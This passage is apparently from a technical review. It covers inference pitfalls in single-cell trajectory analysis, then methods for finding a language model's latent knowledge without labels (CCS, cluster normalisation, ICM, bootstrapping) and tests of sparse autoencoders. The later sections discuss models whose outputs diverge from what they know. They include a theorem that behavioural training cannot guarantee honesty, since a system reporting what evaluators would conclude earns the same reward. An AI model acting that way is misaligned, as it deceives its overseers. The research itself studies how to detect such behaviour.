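In *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation* (2020), Weinreb, Rodriguez-Fraticelli and colleagues tested the link between gene activity and fate more directly. They inserted random DNA sequences into blood progenitors as barcodes. Each cell passes its barcode to its descendants and copies it into RNA, so sequencing a cell's RNA reveals both its gene activity and its lineage.

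After the tagged cells had divided, the researchers sequenced some of them and let their sisters continue to mature. From what the surviving sisters became, the researchers could infer the likely fates of real sequenced cells without relying on any trajectory inference method.

Gene activity contained information about fate, and the researchers could locate states in which cells were already primed to become a particular type. But sister cells also shared a bias towards the same fates, and the gene activity data did not reveal this bias. This is the kind of hidden variable that the 2018 paper had warned about. The missing information may lie, for example, in how a cell packages its DNA, or in genes whose activity is too low for sequencing to measure reliably.

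The researchers also used the barcodes to test algorithms that infer dynamics from snapshots. Cells committed to their fates earlier than the algorithms detected, so an analyst relying on an algorithm would have taken some cells to be uncommitted when their families were already heading towards one fate. Pseudotime did better, as cells progressed through it steadily and consistently. In this system, the evidence supports using snapshots to order cells more than to find when they commit.

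*Computational blueprints for cell fate programming* (2026) reviews methods for controlling what cells become. It similarly treats inferred trajectories as possible developmental paths that do not establish which cells descend from which, and whose usefulness depends on further experiments.

### Testing genes against an order they helped to define

To find genes whose activity changes along an ordering of cells, biologists compute a p-value for each gene. This is the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the gene had no real relation to the ordering. If no gene is related to the ordering, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 5 per cent of them below 0.05.

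An ordinary test of whether a gene changes along a process assumes that the order of the cells is unrelated to random variation in the gene. That assumption is false if the order was computed from the same measurements. Suppose 200 cells of the same type have ten genes that vary independently, at random and by the same amount, so there is no process to find. A method computes a pseudotime by adding up each cell's ten gene counts. Each gene is part of the sum, so it correlates with the sum at about 1/√10, or 0.32. If the order were unrelated to the gene's random variation, the correlation among 200 cells would rarely exceed 0.14, so the test typically gives a p-value below 0.0001. All ten genes will usually appear to change along a process that does not exist.

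Statisticians use the term double dipping for forming and testing a hypothesis on the same data. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, demonstrated the problem by simulating 500 cells with five genes, all drawn from the same distribution. They used an algorithm to divide the cells into two clusters, then tested whether each gene differed between the clusters. All five p-values were small because the algorithm had divided the cells to make the clusters as different as possible. The tutorials for Monocle 3 and Seurat, two popular software packages, used the same data for both steps. A researcher who names a sparse autoencoder latent based on the passages that activate it, then checks the name against those same passages, makes a similar mistake.

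The usual solution of finding the pattern in one half of the cells and testing it in the other does not work here, because the second half also needs pseudotimes, which are computed from those cells' gene activity. Splitting the genes does give valid p-values, since a method can order the cells using half of the genes and test the other half. But the two halves then have to swap roles, so the biologist tests different genes against different orders.

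### PseudotimeDE and count splitting

*PseudotimeDE* (Song and Li, 2021) addressed a related problem: gene tests treat pseudotime as if it were known exactly. The method repeatedly draws 80 per cent of the cells, computes a new pseudotime for them, and shuffles the values among those cells, so that any remaining association with a gene is due to chance. It then compares the strength of the association in the full dataset with the strength of these chance associations.

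The uncertainty can be large. Song and Li simulated a process that splits in two and drew 1,000 subsamples of the cells. Slingshot found the split every time, but Monocle 3 missed it in more than half of the subsamples, even though it had found the split in the full dataset. Across their simulations, PseudotimeDE's p-values for genes that did not change were closer to the expected even spread than those of four other methods.

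Neufeld and colleagues point out that PseudotimeDE does not remove the circularity. In the ten-gene example, each gene in the full dataset has a correlation of about 0.32 with the pseudotime because the pseudotime was computed partly from that gene. Shuffling the pseudotimes destroys this correlation, so the method compares 0.32 with values scattered around zero. When Neufeld and colleagues tried a slightly modified version on data with no trajectory, the p-values were too small. Song and Li's simulated cells did have a trajectory, which probably explains why their results differed. When many genes follow a real process, any one unrelated gene has little influence on the order of the cells.

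Shuffling a gene before computing the pseudotime would preserve the circularity in the comparison, but the method would have to recompute the pseudotime for each shuffle of each gene. With 2,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles each, that means two million runs.

Neufeld and colleagues instead proposed count splitting, which divides the measurements within each cell. A gene's count is the number of its RNA molecules that sequencing recorded, and the method randomly assigns each molecule to a training set or a test set, so a count of eight might become five and three. The biologist computes pseudotime from the training counts of all the cells, then uses the test counts to check each gene for an association with pseudotime. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events, the training and test counts are statistically independent, so the random variation that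 shaped the pseudotime order cannot also produce an association in the test.

Count splitting leaves less information for each step. With an even split, the variance of the estimated effect of pseudotime on a gene roughly doubles, even if the pseudotime is perfect. The method therefore works best when the sequencing recorded many molecules per cell.

The two parts are no longer independent if the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, as gene counts often do. A common alternative, the negative binomial distribution, has variance Λ + Λ²/b, where Λ is the mean and a smaller b means more extra variation. For an even split, the formula that Neufeld and colleagues derived for the correlation between the two parts simplifies to

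k / (k + 2), where k = Λ/b.

The correlation is about 0.05 at k = 0.1, 0.33 at k = 1 and 0.83 at k = 10. Splitting helps little at k = 10. In a real dataset of developing heart cells, most estimates of k were below 1. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) describes a generalisation called data thinning that covers the negative binomial distribution.

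Qu (2026), in *Reducing double-dipping in single-cell topic models with three-way count splitting*, found another way circularity can return after the counts are split. Topic models describe each cell as a mixture of gene programs, which are sets of genes that tend to be active together. Some use an encoder, a network that computes the mixture from the cell's counts. With an ordinary two-way split, a researcher trains the model on one half of the counts and runs the encoder on the other half to get each cell's mixture. Testing genes on that second half is circular because the encoder used the same counts to compute the mixtures.

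Qu measured the effect using 104,400 cells from a study of lupus. In each run, Qu shuffled the counts of 300 real genes among cells of the same type from the same donor, so these genes could have no real relation to the programs. A test that should wrongly flag 5 per cent of cases flagged 36 per cent without splitting the counts and 38 per cent with a two-way split. Dividing the counts into three parts, for training, encoding and testing, reduced the rate to 7.7 per cent. Qu claims a large reduction in false positives, but not exact calibration.

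Even a perfectly calibrated gene test does not show that the cells are going through a process. *Trajectory inference from single-cell genomics data with a process time model* (2025) includes the negative control that the 45-method benchmark lacked, a simulation of four separate clusters of cells with no trajectory between them. Slingshot still fitted a trajectory through the clusters, and tradeSeq found genes that appeared to change along it. Count splitting could not have ruled out this error, because genes that truly differ between clusters also differ along any path connecting them.

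### Accurate forecasts with the wrong lineages

Sampling a tissue on several days gives more information than one snapshot, although each cell is still measured only once. *scTimeBench* (Osakwe, Huang and Li, 2026) tested ten methods that use such time series on eight datasets from four species. Eight of the methods forecast gene activity at later times. The other two use optimal transport to match cells from one time to cells from the next, choosing the matching with the smallest total distance between matched cells.

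The first task was to predict the gene activity of cell populations at times left out of the training data. The method scIMF did best overall, and several others also did well. Rankings depended heavily on the measure used. On the first three datasets, Squidiff ranked first on one of the four measures of distance between predicted and real cells, and last on the other three.

The second task was to preserve the differences between cell types. Osakwe and colleagues clustered the forecast cells and checked whether the clusters matched the types. As a positive control, they ran the same analysis on the original gene activity and confirmed that it could separate the types. Only three methods produced forecasts that separated the types about as well as the original data did.

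For the third task, Osakwe and colleagues used three human datasets for which biologists know which cell types give rise to which. They projected each cell to the next time point, identified its new type, and compared the resulting transitions with the known ones. One score is the number of transitions in both lists divided by the number in either. If there are five true transitions and a method predicts eight, three of them correctly, the score is 3/10. The scores were low, especially for direct transitions, even though the researchers used the correct answers to set each method's threshold for counting a transition. Most methods did no better than a simple baseline that links the cell types with the most strongly correlated gene activity. The two optimal transport methods and OT-CFM, a forecasting method that also uses optimal transport, did best.

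A method can forecast a population well and still get the lineages wrong because of the ambiguity that Weinreb and colleagues described. Suppose there are 50 cells each of types A and B on Monday, and 50 each of types C and D on Tuesday. A method that turns A into C and B into D predicts the same population as one that turns A into D and B into C. Prokop and Gelens similarly rate forecasting separately from finding out how a system's components interact. In their review, they give recurrent neural networks the highest rating for forecasting and the lowest for finding interactions.

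The forecasting and lineage tasks in scTimeBench shared only one dataset, on the early development of the human pancreas, so the comparison between them is not perfectly controlled. But the low lineage scores do not depend on that comparison.

Osakwe and colleagues also tried replacing the sampling times with pseudotime. This improved the recovered lineages overall, most of all in a dataset on the development of the ovaries and testes. In that dataset, the proportion of early germ cells fell, rose and fell again over successive sampling times, probably because of uneven sampling. A model trained on the sampling times stalled before producing egg cells, but the same model trained on pseudotime produced them. Results were mixed in the pancreas data, where the sampling times already followed development closely, and some methods did better with the original times. Sampling time could serve as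 a basis for gold standards in the 45-method benchmark, but these results show that it can be a noisy measure of how far a cell has developed.

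## Contrast-consistent search and the feature it actually finds

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a leading method for finding truth in language models without labels. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2022, arguing that truth obeys rules of logic that few other features in a language model are likely to obey. However, a probe can satisfy the CCS objective perfectly while tracking something other than truth. Researchers have since debated how many other features obey the same rules, and which one CCS finds.

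### How CCS works

CCS works on contrast pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". As described earlier, it first normalises the activations by subtracting the average for each side. A probe turns each normalised activation x into a number between 0 and 1:

p(x) = σ(θ·x + b).

Here θ is a direction in activation space, b is an offset, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the "Yes" half and p⁻ its output for the "No" half, the loss for the pair is the sum of two terms:

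consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every statement, so the confidence term penalises pairs in which neither output is close to 0. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a consistency term of (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and a confidence term of 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a consistency term of 0 and a confidence term of 0.5² = 0.25, so the loss is 0.25.

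Training adjusts θ and b to lower the average loss over all pairs. It does not change the language model and uses no correct answers. After training, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer to a question is "Yes", p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85. CCS then sorts questions into two groups by whether their average is above or below 0.5.

The loss does not determine which side means "Yes", so Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose, reporting whichever reading was more accurate. They also sketched a way to choose without labels, using statements that join two claims with "and", but they did not use it for their reported accuracies.

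### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They mainly compared it with zero-shot answers, obtained by asking the model directly and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Their datasets had equal numbers of each correct answer, so they improved this baseline by shifting its threshold until half the answers fell on each side. Averaged over five of the models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the improved zero-shot answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. The average excludes the sixth model because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

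Choosing the better of two readings also raises the score of a probe that has learned nothing. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) reports an average accuracy of 64 per cent for random probes on five datasets, compared with 71 per cent for CCS. Random probes therefore achieved, without training, 14 of the 21 percentage points by which CCS exceeded 50 per cent.

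CCS is meant to find what a model knows when its output is false, and another experiment came closer to testing this. Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before each prompt to lead the model into answering wrongly. This had little effect on most of the models. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. One would expect this result if CCS had found the model's knowledge, but also if it had found some other feature that matches the correct answers on these datasets and is unaffected by the misleading prefix.

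### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. In their first theorem, they show how to construct a probe that returns any such feature with a loss of zero. If a question has the feature, the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" half of the contrast pair and 0 to the "No" half. If it does not, the probe gives the reverse.

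Suppose the feature is the result of tossing a coin once for each of four questions:

| Question | Correct answer | Coin | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Heads | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | [min(1, 0)]² = 0 |
| Is ice hot? | No | Heads | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | [min(1, 0)]² = 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | Tails | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | [min(0, 1)]² = 0 |
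| Is the Moon a star? | No | Tails | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | [min(0, 1)]² = 0 |

The total loss is zero, the lowest possible value, yet the probe answers only two of the four questions correctly, whichever side counts as "Yes". All 16 possible sequences of four coin tosses allow a probe with zero loss, so the one that matches the correct answers has no lower loss than the others.

The other theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. Given any probe and any target classification of the questions, we can construct a new probe by replacing both outputs, p⁺ and p⁻, with 1 minus their value wherever the original probe's answer differs from the target. The new probe gives the target classification and has exactly the same loss as the original. For instance, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term is 0.01 in both cases.

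For this theorem, Farquhar and colleagues had to correct an asymmetry in the original confidence term, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. If a probe had to give the same output k for every input, the original loss would be (2k − 1)² + k², which is lowest at k = 0.4, although there is no truth-related reason to prefer 0.4 to 0.6. The corrected term uses the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the example, this minimum is 0.1 both before and after the switch.

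The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training finds them or even that a linear probe can express them, since the results of a series of coin tosses will not usually correspond to any direction in a model's activations. Which probe CCS learns depends on the model, the prompts and the training procedure, and it could still be the one for truth. But the theorems do show that a low loss is not enough to conclude that a probe has found knowledge.

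### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS learns in practice on three models: T5-11B, a version of it trained to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and Chinchilla-70B. Most of the tests used IMDb film reviews, BoolQ's yes-or-no questions about a passage, or DBpedia topic classification. They compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA) and with k-means, which sorts the differences between the halves into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all 50 results, whereas Burns and colleagues had trained each CCS probe ten times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

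In the simplest experiment in "Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery", half the prompts, chosen at random, ended with "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". On film reviews with Chinchilla, every label-free method did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA, k-means and a substantial share of the 50 CCS probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts with 100 per cent accuracy. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting point, so the same data and loss led to different features.

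The added words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less. With Chinchilla on topic classification, PCA and k-means still found the correct answer because it was more prominent than the added words.

The added word can affect the result even though both halves of a pair end with it and comparing them should cancel it out. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains this by an interaction between features. Suppose that, along some direction, the halves labelled "positive" and "negative" have the values +3 and −3 when the prompt ends in "Banana", but +1 and −1 when it ends in "Shed". The averages are +2 for the positive halves and −2 for the negative ones. Subtracting the matching average from each half leaves +1 and −1 for a "Banana" pair, and −1 and +1 for a "Shed" pair. The two halves of every pair are now exact opposites, which is what CCS looks for, and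 the sign of the positive half shows which word the prompt ended with.

Real datasets rarely contain a stray word like "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues next inserted a character's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with, then stated that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. In Chinchilla and T5-11B, stating the opinion once was enough to make the label-free methods detect Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL needed several repetitions.

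Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have found something simpler than Alice's beliefs. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's opinion and once in the proposed answer, and a probe may only detect whether the two words match. The experiment therefore shows that the methods missed the sentiment of the review, but it doesn't establish what they found instead.

In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives the wrong answer whenever a text is about a company. It included examples of this but never stated her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave Alice's answer on company texts while performing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer, and T5-FLAN-XXL was unaffected. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in three other models, so the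 evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect of an explicitly stated opinion.

### Prompt wording and agreement with PCA

The choice of prompt can also change the result when nobody has planted a distractor. Farquhar and colleagues tested several prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They compared a plain prompt with one that added instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths, and with another that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". Both additions raised accuracy for Chinchilla, especially with PCA and k-means, but the differences were less systematic in the other two models. These additions should not matter if a method detects the model's knowledge, and a researcher without labels has no principled way to choose between the prompts.

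Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agree more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. If two independent methods were each right 80 per cent of the time, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of questions. Higher agreement suggests that the consistency term, which PCA lacks, contributes little. This is weak evidence on its own, because two quite different methods could also agree by failing on the same hard questions.

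Fry and colleagues give a more direct reason for the similarity. The CCS answer depends only on whether p⁺ is larger than p⁻, which happens exactly when θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) is positive, where x⁺ and x⁻ are the normalised activations of the two halves of the contrast pair. CCS therefore classifies a question by the difference between these activations, which PCA also uses. They conclude that the success of CCS comes mainly from the contrast pairs and that the particular loss function matters less.

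Farquhar and colleagues derive sanity checks for future methods from these experiments. Researchers should add a feature other than knowledge to the prompts, then score the method's output against both that feature and the correct answers. Accuracy on the correct answers alone would have shown that the methods failed on the "Banana" prompts, but not what they had found instead. Researchers should also train a supervised probe on the same modified prompts. The probe worked well in all of these experiments, so the correct answers were still present in the activations and the label-free methods had missed them.

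### Which part of the loss favours prominent features

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, traced the preference for prominent features to the confidence term. They trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7B with 30 seeds per dataset, removing each of the two loss terms in turn. Without the consistency term, accuracy on five datasets stayed between 81 and 100 per cent. Without the confidence term, it fell to between 60 and 70 per cent. The confidence term was supposed to prevent the trivial answer of 0.5 for everything, but when they excluded that answer in training by other means, accuracy was still only 58 to 77 per cent.

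The reason is that activations hardly vary along many directions. Along such a direction, both outputs are close to 0.5, so they add up to about 1 and satisfy the consistency term trivially. The confidence term pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1, which a probe can achieve most easily along a direction in which the activations vary a lot. On film reviews, probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component, where 1 would mean the same direction. This preference for high-variance directions helps the probe find truth when the activations vary most with truth, but hurts when they vary most with something else, as in the earlier example of truth and tone.

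Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to variation. Their method looks for directions along which the sum of the two halves is small compared with how much the activations vary. This has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random seed. Its accuracy was similar to that of CCS. The solution also shows, without labels, when a dataset contains several contrasting features instead of one. They found that the datasets on which CCS was unreliable contained several.

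Their results also qualify the claim that CCS is little more than PCA. With activations taken from the full stop after the answer, PCA scored between 51 and 56 per cent on three datasets where CCS scored at least 92 per cent, so the consistency requirement can evidently matter a great deal. But a relative measure would not solve the problem of the added words. In the numerical example, the halves of every "Banana" and "Shed" pair add up to exactly zero, so the added words meet the consistency requirement as well as truth could.

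Fry and colleagues tried another objective, which rewards a large distance between the two halves of a pair and penalises variation in their midpoints:

loss = (λ − 1)·σ_d² + λ·σ_m².

Here σ_d² measures the distances along the chosen direction, σ_m² measures the variation of the midpoints, and λ balances the two. With λ = 0, the method is PCA on the differences. With the best λ, accuracy averaged 75.6 per cent, compared with 71.1 for CCS and 73.1 for PCA. But λ was chosen using labels, so the method is not label-free in this form, and it was not tested with distractors.

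They also advise against reading CCS outputs as probabilities. In one comparison using two parts of UnifiedQA, the probe with more confident outputs was right 52 per cent of the time, while the probe with outputs close to 0.5 was right 98 per cent of the time. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still presents the output of CCS as the model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true.

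### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractors before training the probe. They averaged the two halves of each contrast pair, which keeps what the halves share, such as the final word, and cancels most of what distinguishes them, including which half is true. They then sorted these averages into clusters and normalised the "Yes" and "No" halves separately within each cluster.

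In the numerical example, the "Banana" pairs would form one cluster, with averages of +3 and −3. Subtracting these averages leaves zero, and the same happens for the "Shed" pairs, so the distractor disappears. The truth signal remains because each cluster contains some questions whose answer is "Yes" and some whose answer is "No".

Cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53 to 77 per cent when film reviews had random words added, and that of PCA from 51 to 81 per cent. A supervised probe reached 94 per cent. When the prompts included Alice's explicit opinion, CCS improved from 56 to 77 per cent, but PCA only from 68 to 69 per cent. The method made no difference to the effect of prompt wording, and Laurito and colleagues had not expected it to. They distinguish distractors, which researchers can try to remove, from prompts that change the knowledge feature itself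 by making the model simulate someone more or less knowledgeable.

The improvement did not carry over to a harder test. Canavan and colleagues applied cluster normalisation to pairs of solutions to school maths problems, with a prompt that mentioned a professor's numerical answer. Neither CCS nor PCA became appreciably more accurate. This may be because each prompt contains a different number, so the activations may not fall into two neat clusters as they do with "Banana" and "Shed".

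### Searching for answers that predict one another

A newer family of methods works with the model's answers instead of its activations. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced, looks for a set of labels that fit together according to the model. The score of a set of labels is

U = α·P − I,

where P measures how well the model can predict each label after seeing all the others, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance. The search starts with a few randomly labelled examples, eight for instance. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model considers most likely given the rest, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally also if the score falls, so as not to get stuck. The researchers can then fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

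ICM might have to label the claims "lying is more harmless than honesty" and "hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code", along with the reverse of each. Logically, one claim in each pair must be true and the other false, so there are four possible sets of labels. Two of these apply the same standard to both pairs. Of those two, the set that treats honesty and correct code as more harmless is more predictable to the model, because it fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless". ICM can therefore also choose which side is "true", which CCS cannot.

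The paper presents predictability as an answer to the objection of Farquhar and colleagues that too many features satisfy simple logic. On ordinary benchmarks the gain over CCS was large, even though the researchers used labels to pick the best layer and direction for CCS:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
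| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from human raters) |

The paper includes a test designed to make ICM fail. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, but the prompt asked only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The method can bring out a concept that is already prominent for the model under the given prompt, but not an arbitrary one. Whether the most prominent concept is the right one depends on luck or careful prompting.

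Much simpler methods achieve most of the same improvement. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that showing models a few examples with random labels was alone enough to close 53 to 93 per cent of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of prompts with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so a large part of the gain must come from making the task and its format clear to the model. Bootstrapping, which uses the model's own answers as examples for the next round, closed 83 to 100 per cent of the gap when combined with a check for contradictions.

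Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA result for ICM depends partly on the correct labels. The consistency check for that dataset requires two answers to the same question to get the same label if both are true or both are false. If the model labels one obviously wrong answer as false, the check therefore requires the other wrong answers to that question to be labelled false too. When they ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46 per cent, and a user without correct labels would not have known when to stop.

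### Newer methods against prominent distractors

Canavan and colleagues (some of whom had also worked on the bootstrapping study) then tested several methods on data with distractors. The methods included CCS, PCA, ensembles of many probes, probes trained with labels on an easier task, and bootstrapped prompting, which produces labels about as accurate as those from ICM with much less compute.

Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy in the maths task with a professor's opinion. Most lost less than five points with extra punctuation in one of the two solutions, and less than two with a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most prominent of the three features for the model. This fits the results, but they inferred the order of prominence from those same results rather than measuring it separately.

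No method avoided every distractor. On the political statements described earlier, only ensembles of principal components followed factual correctness more closely than political leaning. The researchers also asked whether news comments were sexually explicit. Here the ensembles' answers, like those of every other method except bootstrapped prompting, matched the comments' toxicity at least about as well as their explicitness. A user with unlabelled data could not have known which of the two methods to trust in each case.

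Another test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method should be confident about the maths and undecided about the opinions. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the maths solutions. A result of 50 per cent would mean that the scores were distributed the same way for both. None of the methods that lacked labels for the task reached 60 per cent. They report in a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), that bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. CCS had learned a feature that separates maths from politics, which satisfies its loss but is unrelated to truth. The researchers concede that this mixture is unrealistic and makes such an error easy.

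CCS and PCA unexpectedly did at least as well when trained only on wrong solutions as when trained on balanced data. If every solution is wrong, the half of each contrast pair that calls the solution true is always false, so subtracting the average for those halves should remove information about truth along with the wording. Training only on correct solutions did make both methods significantly worse. The usual account of how normalisation works is evidently incomplete.

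Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that fine-tune the model, so their results for bootstrapped prompting are only indirect evidence about ICM with fine-tuning. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no feedback training that depends only on a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. As with the two reporters in the diamond story, a system that reports what its evaluators would conclude earns the same reward as an honest one whenever the evaluators are right. The theorem does not establish how likely the dishonest outcome is.

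This theorem doesn't cover methods that read activations, because two systems with the same behaviour can differ internally. Whether these methods can identify a model's knowledge depends largely on how many of its features resemble truth. Burns has argued that there may be few enough for researchers to list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They argue that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and that each of these sets of beliefs can satisfy the same rules of logic as the model's own.

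## Sparse dictionaries tested on artificial activations

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to list all the features that a layer uses. Nobody has the correct list for a real language model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations, which they make by adding up feature directions they choose. Two groups published large tests of this kind in 2026, and they disagree about which type of SAE works best.

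### How an SAE learns a dictionary

An SAE's encoder computes the latents' coefficients z from an activation x, and its decoder uses the latents' directions, the columns of W_dec, to turn them into a reconstruction x̂:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

In the simplest version, f sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to lower the average of this loss over many activations:

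‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the coefficients, so a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. Researchers call the number of active latents L0. Neither term refers to the model's features, but researchers hope that the directions that give a good sparse reconstruction are also the ones the model uses.

Other types of SAE control sparsity differently. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposed TopK for language models. TopK keeps the k largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch, so the number of latents used varies between inputs but averages k. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs must reconstruct the activation several times, for example from the first 128 latents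 and then from the first 512, which pushes general concepts into the early latents. Matching pursuit has no separate encoder. It picks the latent closest to the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats with what is left.

An SAE has recovered a feature if one of its latents points in the feature's direction and fires when the feature is present. Reconstructing the activations well does not guarantee either condition.

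### A perfect reconstruction from the wrong direction

Suppose two features point in perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and always fire together at equal strength. Every activation is then a multiple of (1, 1). A single latent pointing along (1, 1)/√2 reconstructs all of them perfectly, so the explained variance is 100 per cent. But the latent's cosine similarity with each true feature is about 0.71, because it points 45 degrees away from both.

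The sparsity penalty gives this wrong answer a lower loss than the right one. To reconstruct (1, 1), an SAE with the two true features needs two coefficients of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The merged latent needs one coefficient of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* examines this problem in a model with two hidden dimensions.

If the two features always fire together, nobody could tell from the activations that there are two of them. If they sometimes fire separately, the activations contain that information, but an SAE can still reduce its error by merging them. Suppose both features fire in half the samples and each fires alone in a quarter, always at strength 1. The SAE has two latents but may use only one per sample. If its latents match the two true features, it misses one feature whenever both fire, so its average squared error is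 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the second latent is replaced with one that combines both features equally, the SAE makes an error only when the second feature fires alone. Its best approximation to (0, 1) is then (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5, so the average error falls to 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

Allowing two active latents would remove this advantage, because the true features could then reconstruct every sample perfectly. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports the same effect in toy experiments, where an SAE whose L0 is too low can reconstruct better by mixing correlated features than by learning the correct ones.

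### Scoring directions and firing

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the latents' directions match those of the true features. It pairs latents with features one to one to maximize total absolute cosine similarity, then averages that similarity over the pairs. If there are fewer latents than features, the unpaired features are left out of the average.

Suppose there are three perpendicular features, A, B and C, and three latents. Two latents are exact copies of A, and the third is B and C merged. Only one copy can be paired with A (similarity 1). The merged latent is paired with B (0.71), which leaves the second copy of A to be paired with C (0). The MCC is the mean of these similarities, (1 + 0.71 + 0)/3 = 0.57.

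A more lenient score finds the nearest latent for each feature and lets several features match the same latent. It gives 1, 0.71 and 0.71, which average 0.80. A third score is the share of features whose nearest latent has a similarity above 0.8, which here is one of the three. The same dictionary therefore scores 0.57, 0.80 or 33 per cent, depending on the method.

The firing F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent fires, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Suppose each feature fires on 100 samples, and each copy of A fires on a different half of A's samples. Both copies have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so their F1 is 0.67. If B and C fire together on 60 samples, the merged latent fires on the 140 samples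 that contain either. As a detector for B, it has a precision of 100/140 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.83. The average over the three latents is 0.72, even though C has no latent of its own.

### 3,200 random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 features were active in each activation, independently of one another and at slightly varying strengths. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity to the nearest latent was above 0.8.

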